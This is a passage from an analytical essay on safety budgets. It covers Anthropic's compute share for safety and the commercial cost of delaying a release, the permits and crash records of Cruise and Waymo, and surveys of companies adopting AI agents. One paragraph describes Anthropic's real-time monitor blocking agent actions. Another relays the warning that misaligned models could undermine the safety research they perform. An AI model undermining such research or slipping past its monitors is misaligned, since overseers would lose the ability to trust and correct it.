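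The prospectus followed on October 26. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and made an operating loss of $693 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Buntz's magazine, R&D World, put research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the same six months, more than the drug makers Merck and Eli Lilly spent on their ongoing research. The $9.74 billion is about 57 percent of Anthropic's operating costs and covers all the company's research, so it doesn't show how much went to safety.

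Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, offers a better clue by describing how the company divides its compute. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI systems took about 12 percent.

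Combined with Epoch AI's estimate, this gives a rough ceiling in dollars. If Anthropic had used all of its nearly $10 billion of third-quarter compute for research, 6 percent would be about $600 million. The true figure is probably much lower, because much of the compute served customers. The calculation also assumes one week in July was typical of the quarter.

Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the percentage doesn't measure its total effort on safety, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). The caveat seems fair, since a month spent studying why a model lied may cost a good deal in salary and very little in chips. For the same reason, Anthropic's 6 percent and the 1 to 2 percent reported for Superalignment don't show that Anthropic cares several times as much about safety.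 The OpenAI figure also covers one team and may be a share of all the company's compute.

The same disclosure described how Anthropic supervises its own AI agents. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions that agents made in August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another system reviewed what agents had already done and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. About 50 of these reached a human reviewer. Supervision on this scale depends mainly on compute and, like the bank's monitoring software in the first section, serves both kinds of safety.

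Anthropic has occasionally announced a dollar amount for a single project. When it gave a group of organizations early access to Claude Mythos, a model it had not released to the public, it committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in cash donations to open-source security groups. The credits are valued at the prices Anthropic charges, but they cost the company only the computing needed to provide them.

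### What a delay puts at stake

A developer that holds back a model for more testing loses sales, on top of what it spends on safety research. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that delaying releases for safety reasons could slow it relative to its rivals. It also reported that over 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue came from model versions released in the previous six months.

An amendment filed on November 2 put that quarter's revenue at $16.956 billion, so at least $13.6 billion came from recent versions, or about $4.5 billion a month. Most customers would presumably keep using the older version during a month's delay, so only part of this revenue would be at risk. If a tenth of that monthly revenue went to a rival for one month, Anthropic would lose about $450 million.

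Lost growth could cost more. Revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, which is about 13.6 percent a month. If that growth depended on new models and a delay pushed everything back by one month, revenue for the quarter would have been 12 percent lower:

$16.96 billion × (1 − 1/1.136) ≈ $2.0 billion

This is more than three times the $600 million ceiling on safety compute for the same quarter. The estimate is probably high, since some growth comes from customers who find new uses for models they already have. It is also revenue rather than profit, and Anthropic would save some computing costs if it served fewer requests. Even so, waiting a month could easily cost Anthropic more than a full quarter of computing for safety research. Waiting may be the most expensive safety measure, so a budget that left out its cost would be incomplete.

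Anthropic's customers can also leave quickly. Rubio-Licht (2026) points out in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that most of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and that much of it has no long-term contract behind it. The third quarter may be an example, as growth slowed from 144 percent in the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown largely to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI had an impressive competitor, though he also mentioned claims that summer is a slow season.

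Anthropic's obligations are much less flexible. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with around $448 billion due before the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages roughly $105 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic must keep growing quickly to pay for chips it has already promised to buy, and each delay makes this harder.

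Compute seems to have been Anthropic's bottleneck in 2026, as it probably was OpenAI's in 2023. Hausmann and colleagues looked for bottlenecks by asking what people would pay, and Anthropic was paying a lot for compute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on $5 billion of compute bought at short notice. It said such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Anthropic had enough money for safety research, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, but its safety researchers were competing for expensive chips with every other part of the company that used them.

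### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that businesses may choose it partly because of its focus on safety, and that a safety failure could cost it revenue. If so, safety helps it keep customers even when safety isn't the main thing holding sales back. Anthropic would then have a commercial reason not to neglect safety now, although the bottleneck explanation might suggest that it would.

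Large customers make this plausible. About 250 customers had each paid Anthropic more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. If ten of them left after a safety failure, Anthropic would lose at least $100 million a year. A bank or hospital group of that size usually has lawyers and security staff who would ask what went wrong.

This incentive has limits, which a small calculation can show. Suppose another month of testing lowers the chance of a serious failure by Δp, a failure would cost the company L in lost revenue, and the delay costs D. Delay then pays commercially if

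Δp × L > D

If D is the $2.0 billion above and a failure would cost Anthropic one quarter's revenue, about $17 billion, the extra testing has to cut the risk of failure by at least 12 percentage points to be worth it. If customers value safety so much that a failure would cost a full year's revenue, $68 billion, a cut of 3 points is enough. A reputation for safety therefore gives the company a stronger reason to be careful.

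Suppose that testing cuts the risk by one percentage point, and the failure would do $1 trillion of damage to the public. The expected benefit to society is $10 billion, five times the cost of the delay. Anthropic's expected benefit is $170 million if it stands to lose a quarter's revenue, or $680 million if it stands to lose a year's. Both are less than the cost of the delay, so a company that cared only about revenue would release the model. Lawsuits could narrow the gap between the company's benefit and society's, but a company can't pay out more than it has. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

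All the numbers except the revenue figures are invented, but the gap doesn't depend on them because it follows from external costs. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes Anthropic for writing at length about what investors could lose but little about what everyone else could lose. He proposes a second prospectus for the public. The imbalance isn't surprising, because the law that governs share sales exists to protect investors.

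Anthropic's legal form is supposed to correct for this. As a public benefit corporation, it must also weigh the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These are the people who bear external costs. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can also choose a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz is unimpressed by the trust, which looks to him like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

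Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone, although it has called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but the other measures have to apply across the industry. Evaluators cost little compared with a month's delay, so on this reading Anthropic will take cheap precautions by itself and expensive ones only if its competitors take them too.

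Anthropic may still be sincere. If one developer stops and the others continue, it may lose its customers and influence without making the world much safer. But a company that wanted only profit would say the same thing, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether Anthropic is sincere.

The dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence because it has already put business at risk. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other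 customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The company evidently accepts some losses for its principles, but refusing a customer doesn't use chips or delay a model. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about how much Anthropic would spend on research or how long it would hold back a release.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In the November amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic progress due to AI in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments. Rijo explains that meeting this definition would trigger extra safety rules. If Anthropic kept those rules as they were, the success of its business plan would give it the same commercial reason to pay for safety as other if-then commitments do.

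### What outsiders cannot learn

American law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying, so Anthropic's figures are public. The company spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, partly on AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its safety research probably costs far more, but the best public evidence of that spending is a percentage for one week in July.

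Data from one week can't show whether safety's share of compute changed when the bottleneck changed. The July figure would suggest that safety was getting a smaller share if the share had been 10 percent a year earlier, and a larger one if it had been 3 percent. In either case, the amount of compute used for safety could have risen, because total compute was growing about fourfold each year.

Both the amount and the meaning of "safety" are uncertain. The 6 percent could be mostly research on keeping future systems under control, or mostly work that makes Claude more reliable for paying customers. The two would have very different implications if customers stopped worrying about safety. Anthropic disclosed separate figures for AI-driven research and safety, but AI systems now do some of the safety research, so the figures can't be added together without knowing whether the categories overlap.

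Staff numbers have similar problems. Outsiders know that Superalignment had about 25 members when it ended because people at OpenAI told a reporter. Those who stayed may have continued the same research under another name or started improving products, and a count of employees would not distinguish the two. Such counts may also become less useful if models take over more safety research, because a company could then expand that research without hiring anyone, and salaries would be a worse measure of safety spending than compute. Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". It added that misaligned models could undermine the research they carry out, so more compute would not guarantee better safety work.

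Outsiders learned of OpenAI's missing compute only because insiders talked. At the time, departing employees had to sign an agreement that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never tried to enforce it and was revising its paperwork. But Kahn's sources still feared for their jobs or their shares, and other employees may have kept quiet.

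Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how it divides its compute. If they regularly publish the share of compute that goes to safety and explain what they count, outsiders could see for the first time whether that share rises when safety problems hold back a release and falls when they don't.

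## Robotaxis: Cruise, Waymo and permission to operate

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. In California, a company needs the state's permission to run one, and the state can withdraw it. A company that can't persuade the state that its cars are safe can't sell rides there, which makes permission an unusually clear bottleneck. Outsiders can often identify the day safety concerns held up a robotaxi service, but they can rarely tell when such concerns hold up an AI model.

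### How California grants and withdraws permission

Robotaxi companies in California need permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. A company first tests them with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply to deploy them. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers. It issues separate permits for pilot services, which must be free, and for deployment, which allows fares. A company must hold the DMV's permit before it can get the CPUC's.

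The DMV updated its rules in April 2026. Makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). They must also submit "a structured safety case", which is an organized argument, with evidence, that their hardware, software and operations are safe.

The mileage requirement is easy to meet, since fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile phase in ten days. Waymo estimates that human drivers where it operates have about four injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average human driver would have about an 82 percent chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A clean test record is therefore weak evidence of safety, and much depends on the safety case.

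The DMV can suspend a permit or restrict it to certain roads. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

### What Cruise left out

In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and General Motors (GM) owned about 80 percent of Cruise.

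On October 2 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet, and she suffered serious injuries. Cruise later explained that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

Cruise did not fully disclose the dragging to regulators or reporters. It had a 45-second video that showed the whole incident, but regulators saw only part of it. Cruise said its internet connection had failed, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the CPUC suspended the company's permission to carry passengers. Cruise then halted driverless rides nationwide.

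Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what had happened. Its 195-page report, published in January 2024, found no intent to deceive regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) quotes its findings of "a failure of leadership within Cruise", poor internal processes and an "us versus them" attitude. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out that the firm represented both Cruise and GM. The report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but left out GM's, so it provides less evidence of what GM wanted than of what Cruise's staff did.

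The firm's recommendations covered crisis response, credibility with regulators and legal compliance, according to Smart Cities Dive. But Cruise's driving may also have been a problem. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had about 14 crashes per million miles, slightly fewer than human ride-hail drivers. Cruise's had about 59 in its pilot service and 64 in deployment, well above the human benchmark. Cruise had driven less than a million miles, so its rates are rough, but they suggest that a company could win a permit even if its cars drove worse than human ride-hail drivers.

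### Where GM's money went

Some of Cruise's response fits the idea that a bottleneck increases investment in safety. The chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine other executives, and in February 2024 it hired its first chief safety officer. It also went back to testing with human drivers at the wheel.

Cruise laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff, in December 2023. GM had lost $2.7 billion on Cruise that year and planned to cut its spending there by about $1 billion in 2024. In June 2024, it put in another $850 million to keep the company running. By December 2024, GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. That month it stopped funding robotaxis and moved the technical staff to driver-assistance features for its own cars. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

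Safety's share of spending would be a misleading measure here. If Cruise had spent 10 percent of its budget on safety and kept that amount constant while its total spending fell from $2.7 billion to $1.7 billion, safety's share would have risen to about 16 percent.

The withdrawal is easier to understand if the cost of waiting is included. Let p be the chance that the company regains permission and builds a working business, V the value of that business, S the cost of the safety work, k the yearly cost of keeping the company going, and T the wait in years. Staying in the business pays if

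p × V > S + k × T

If k is $1 billion a year, the wait is three years and the chance of success is 50 percent, the business has to be worth more than $6 billion to justify the wait, even if GM spends nothing on safety. Safety work costing $200 million would raise that figure only to $6.4 billion. A company may therefore give up because it can't afford the wait, even if safety work is cheap.

GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the lost permit was probably only part of the reason. But Cruise lost a year without it, while Waymo kept carrying passengers. The fines were tiny by comparison, with the CPUC, the federal safety regulator and the Justice Department together collecting about $2.1 million. The power to stop deployment was a much stronger incentive, though in this case it did more to shrink Cruise than to make its cars safer.

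### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had been working for years to show that its cars were safe. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes comparisons with human drivers as one of many methods for deciding whether a system is ready, alongside simulation and tests on closed courses. Waymo looked for a benchmark that reflected a normal, safe driver, rather than only people driving at their worst. It compared collisions of different severity in the conditions where the cars would operate.

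Its public safety page uses an easier benchmark, the average of everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo argues that this shows how its cars change safety on today's roads, and that nobody has good mileage figures for attentive drivers alone. By March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver, with these crash rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
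|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |

The gains varied a lot by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 340 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 13. It had 6 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with the 81 the benchmark predicted. Front-to-rear crashes were only 48 percent lower, perhaps because even a careful robotaxi can't do much to stop the driver behind from hitting it. By September, Waymo had driven 271 million miles with 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicted, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

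To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers used police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. They also assumed that 32 percent of human injury crashes are not reported to police, so they divided the recorded rate by 0.68. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.66, and the reduction in injury crashes would be 73 percent instead of 82 percent. If the true share of unreported crashes is lower, the correction overstates Waymo's advantage, but it can't account for most of the difference.

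Waymo's own researchers made these estimates, so outside checks matter. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published a study covering roughly 50 million miles. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than human drivers and 90 percent fewer than people driving the newest cars.

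Estimates for individual cities are much less settled. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found a 35 percent reduction in San Francisco and 71 percent in Los Angeles. Waymo's figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco, at 90 percent, than in Los Angeles, at 62 percent. Its human benchmark for San Francisco is three times that for Los Angeles, so the choice of benchmark may explain much of the difference. Both sources still found Waymo safer in both cities.

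Critics have also objected that Waymo drives only on city roads it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and that deaths are too rare to compare its record with that of human drivers. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, fewer than three deaths would be expected over Waymo's 220.6 million miles, so a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

### Investors back the company with a permit

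Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, two months before GM gave up on Cruise. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company raised another $16 billion at that valuation in February 2026 and took out a $5 billion loan in October. The rules that helped push GM out of the business may have made Waymo more attractive to investors, because a permit that rivals struggle to get protects its holder from competition.

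The new money was mainly for growth. Waymo plans to expand its fleet from about 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Where it already has permission to operate, money for cars may now be the bottleneck. Waymo gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, points out that its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. More cars might therefore add fewer rides than Waymo hopes.

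The business still loses money. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller ventures, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's safety spending, so outsiders can't tell how much of the new money went to safety.

### Safety work after the permits

Crash rates are the best substitute for the missing budget figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison covering 7.1 million miles, which found that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80 percent below the human benchmark. By March 2026, Waymo had driven 31 times as far, and the reduction was 82 percent. Its driving evidently didn't deteriorate once it could charge fares. Waymo's total safety effort probably grew, because each new city brings new situations. But the effort per mile may well have shrunk, because one software fix applies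 to every car.

Other evidence from 2026 is less favorable to Waymo. In May, the company paused freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. It filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen such cases, and resumed freeway service later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

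The DMV barred Waymo from California freeways on November 11, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until the company shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo's crash comparisons did little to help its case because they cover only surface streets. The company also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It may have done so out of caution, or to keep other regulators from following California.

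Waymo then filed two more recalls covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy in late November. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo finished the software update for that recall on November 6, before the ban, so a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic is a better explanation for the update than the loss of permission.

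Federal regulators are also asking whether Waymo's earlier fix for robotaxis passing stopped school buses failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Two federal agencies are separately investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

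The state can reimpose this bottleneck after granting a permit, so Waymo has a reason to keep spending on safety as it expands, but mainly on problems that regulators are likely to notice. Investors seem unworried by the freeway ban. In early December Waymo was discussing an employee share sale at a valuation of about $140 billion, according to Eastmoney's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026). Waymo's cars could still use ordinary streets, so the ban threatened much less revenue than Cruise's suspension had.

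### Tesla's different approach

Tesla started from driver-assistance software in cars it had already sold. Because a human remains responsible for the driving, Tesla could sell the software and collect data from millions of cars without a driverless permit. Tesla's system relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and laser sensors.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. Texas did not yet require a state permit for driverless cars. In the San Francisco area, Tesla offered rides with a human at the wheel, which let it carry passengers without California's driverless permits. A company can therefore operate without a driverless permit by paying a human to supervise or by starting in a more lenient state. Both options make permission to operate depend less on safety spending, though a human supervisor is also a safety measure,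 and keeping one in every car is expensive.

### Why general-purpose AI is different

Robotaxis show that a public authority can make safety a condition of sale, but regulators have unusually good information about them. Crashes happen on public streets, often in front of witnesses, and the company has to report them. Regulators know who operated the car and can compare robotaxis' crashes per mile with those of human drivers. When a chatbot gives someone harmful advice, the conversation is usually private, the harm may appear months later, and there is no obvious unit of use, like a mile, for calculating a rate of harm. If another company built the product on the developer's model, it may also be unclear which company should fix the problem.

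The money in this case paid for deployment assurance. Waymo has a commercial reason to prevent crashes because it can lose its permit over them, even when the victims are pedestrians and not customers. A regulator could create a similar incentive for general-purpose AI, but it would need a way to recognize danger before harm occurred.

Counting accidents can't provide that evidence for catastrophic risks. To show with 95 percent confidence that an event happens no more than r times per mile, a company needs to drive about 3/r miles without one. For human drivers' rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 250 million miles. Society tolerates some road deaths while companies collect this evidence, but it can't wait for a few AI catastrophes to learn how often they happen. A regulator would have to rely on tests and arguments about how a model might behave, which are harder to check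 than a crash record.

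## Companies adopting AI agents: their stated obstacles and safety budgets

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to use AI agents, whereas robotaxis need a regulator's approval to carry passengers, so outsiders have to ask companies what is stopping them. Repeated surveys by consultancies suggest that security worries were a major obstacle at the end of 2025 and that running costs had also become one by the middle of 2026. It is less clear that costs replaced security worries.

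### Security worries at the end of 2025

McKinsey surveyed about 500 organizations in December 2025 and January 2026 for its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), and asked about the main obstacles to using agents at full scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the complete results. Security and risk concerns came first, at 62 percent, followed by technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty (38 percent each), gaps in responsible AI tools (36 percent), tight budgets (34 percent) and unclear business value (32 percent).

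Sixty-two percent of respondents counted security among their main obstacles, but many of them may have had a bigger one. The shares for all the answers add up to 303 percent, so the average respondent must have chosen about three. Both publications nevertheless describe security as the top or primary obstacle for that 62 percent.

The choice of respondents probably mattered too. McKinsey surveyed people responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment, and a head of risk sees more projects fail a security review than fail because nobody wants to use them. In another 2026 study, McKinsey asked thousands of business leaders what was holding agents back. They cited the difficulty of changing how people work and departments that don't cooperate, according to SecureWorld's *Agentic AI Adoption Gap Is a Security and Change Management Problem*.

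But security also ranked high among executives. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveys American business leaders every quarter. In its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, respondents most often named cybersecurity as one of the greatest barriers to the goals of their AI strategy, at 80 percent, up from 68 percent at the start of the year. Data privacy rose from 53 to 77 percent. When asked about deploying agents, however, respondents most often named the complexity of the systems, at 65 percent.

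### A possible shift in early 2026

The best evidence that the bottleneck moved comes from another KPMG question, about what makes it hard to demonstrate a return on AI. The answers changed dramatically within one quarter, as KPMG's slides for early 2026 show:

| Barrier to demonstrating a return | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks such as privacy and cybersecurity | 74% | 58% |
| Difficulty scaling AI projects | 33% | 65% |
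| Employees' lack of skills | 25% | 62% |
| Difficulty measuring indirect or long-term benefits | 34% | 59% |

Risk dropped from first to last of the four. This is roughly what we would expect if companies had solved enough of their security problems to start using AI widely, then found wide use difficult for other reasons.

But the four shares add up to 166 percent in the first column and 244 percent in the second, so respondents chose many more answers in 2026. Companies may have met more obstacles, or KPMG may have changed the questionnaire. A new questionnaire is plausible because the American survey became part of a new global one that quarter, according to KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026).

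The same survey series contains another swing that is hard to believe. KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) reported that 42 percent of organizations had deployed agents in the third quarter of 2025, but the figure was 26 percent in the fourth quarter and 54 percent in the quarter after that. So many large companies are very unlikely to have removed their agents in the autumn and brought them back in the winter. A different mix of respondents or a different definition of deployment is a better explanation. The apparent fall in deployment was 16 points, exactly as large as the fall in risk as a barrier, so the fall in risk deserves similar caution.

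The question is also about returns, so it is a poor measure of how widely companies use agents. A company can have agents in every department and still be unable to show a return on them.

Other answers suggest that worry about security hardly changed. In the first quarter of 2026, 91 percent of American leaders said that data security, privacy and risk would influence their AI strategy over the next six months, and 92 percent said so in the second quarter. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) counted only those who called a factor a "great concern". For security, the share was 33 percent in both quarters, the highest of eight factors. The other seven all rose, which narrowed the gap. For example, access to cheaper models went from 15 to 22 percent, and pressure to demonstrate value to investors or the board went from 19 to 24 percent.

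By the second quarter, KPMG's American survey also listed different obstacles to deploying agents. KPMG's slides show data readiness and access first, at 58 percent, followed by a lack of human oversight skills (43 percent), complexity (38 percent), technical skills gaps (37 percent) and a poor understanding of AI costs (35 percent). This list of the biggest challenges omits security but still includes safety, since staff need oversight skills to judge when to overrule an agent. A lack of data access can mean that nobody has built the technical connection or that the security department won't give permission.

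The same problem affects "difficulty scaling" in the first table. Suppose a bank tests an agent successfully in one branch, then waits eight months for approval to use it in the other 200. One manager might call this a scaling problem and another a security problem, and both would be right.

Differences between industries offer some support for the idea that the bottleneck moves as adoption advances. In early 2026, KPMG separately surveyed 100 American leaders in each of several industries. In technology, 80 percent of companies were deploying agents, and the leading obstacle to deployment was data readiness and access. In banking, 47 percent were deploying agents, and 92 percent of leaders named data privacy as the greatest barrier to their AI strategy. Perhaps banks still faced a limit that technology companies had mostly passed. However, banks have stricter legal duties and more sensitive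 data, so they may never follow the same path.

### When running costs become the limit

AI developers usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. An agent uses many more tokens than a chatbot because it plans, uses other software, reads the results and tries again. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that agents need 5 to 30 times as much computing as chatbot queries. If a chatbot answer costs 2 cents, a company with a million jobs a month would pay $20,000 a month to use a chatbot and $100,000 to $600,000 to use agents.

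*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted from May 4 to June 8, 2026. One in five said operating costs had constrained their organization's use of AI. The share was highest in technology (25 percent) and financial institutions (24 percent).

KPMG found a much larger share at about the same time. It surveyed 2,145 leaders in 20 countries between April 28 and May 25, and 49 percent said their organization had delayed or scaled back agents "because the expected costs began to outweigh the value generated". About another fifth said their organization had questioned agents for that reason without changing anything.

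The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. McKinsey asked whether costs had limited the use of AI. KPMG asked whether costs had exceeded value, which can happen because an agent is expensive or because it doesn't work well. A company that cancels a useless agent can truthfully answer yes to KPMG, even though a lower price might not have changed its decision. KPMG also included the reason in its question, so respondents who had delayed an agent for several reasons may have agreed that cost was one of them.

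Costs seem to constrain heavy users more often. McKinsey defined "high performers" as the 6 percent of respondents who credited AI with at least 5 percent of their organization's operating profit and with significant value. Eighteen percent of them said costs had limited their use of coding agents, compared with 6 percent of other respondents. This fits the idea that costs start to limit companies after they have overcome earlier obstacles. But there were only 92 high performers, and they reported cost limits on other AI tools about as often as other respondents did.

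It is also unclear how firm the limit is. Blake reports that about 93 percent of participants in KPMG's third-quarter 2026 survey had exceeded their AI budgets, while the share of large companies deploying or developing agents rose from 53 to 62 percent. Unlike the invented firm in the first section, real companies evidently go over budget and carry on. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organizations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that exceeded its approved cost.

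Only 26 percent of the American leaders in KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) said the operating costs of their AI systems were fully visible. Some of what companies call a cost problem may therefore be uncertainty about costs. A finance chief who can't predict next month's bill may reject an agent that would have been worth the money.

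The first section suggested looking for a jump in use after one limit eased while the others stayed the same. AI has become much cheaper. Blake cites Stanford's calculation that the price of matching the performance of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between late 2022 and late 2024. AI use grew quickly in those years, but models also became much more capable and chatbots became familiar, so it is impossible to tell how much of the growth came from lower prices. Companies then moved to stronger models and longer tasks. Michael Chui of McKinsey observes that token use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen.

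If cost becomes the main limit on companies' use of agents, some safety measures will look more expensive. A company that has a second model check every action of an agent also pays for the second model's tokens. If the checks add 20 percent to the cost of each task, a fixed budget covers a sixth fewer tasks. When security approval was the main limit, the same checks might have let the company run more tasks by making approval easier to get.

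### Why these answers don't form a trend

It is tempting to put the surveys in order and read them as a story in which security gives way to scaling and then to cost. But they asked different people different questions:

| Survey | When | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | About 500 organizations, AI risk and investment specialists | Main obstacles to fully scaling agents | Security and risk, 62% |
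| KPMG, US | Feb 17–Mar 17, 2026 | 237 leaders, firms with revenue of $1 billion or more | Barriers to demonstrating a return | Difficulty scaling, 65% |
| KPMG, US | Apr 28–May 25, 2026 | 204 leaders, firms with revenue of $1 billion or more | Biggest challenges in deploying agents | Data readiness and access, 58% |
| KPMG, global | Apr 28–May 25, 2026 | 2,145 leaders, mostly firms with revenue of $50 million or more | Whether agents' costs had outweighed their value | Delayed or scaled back, 49% |
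| Tinkoff and colleagues | May 4–Jun 8, 2026 | 1,719 people, firms of all sizes | Whether operating costs had constrained AI use | Yes, 20% |

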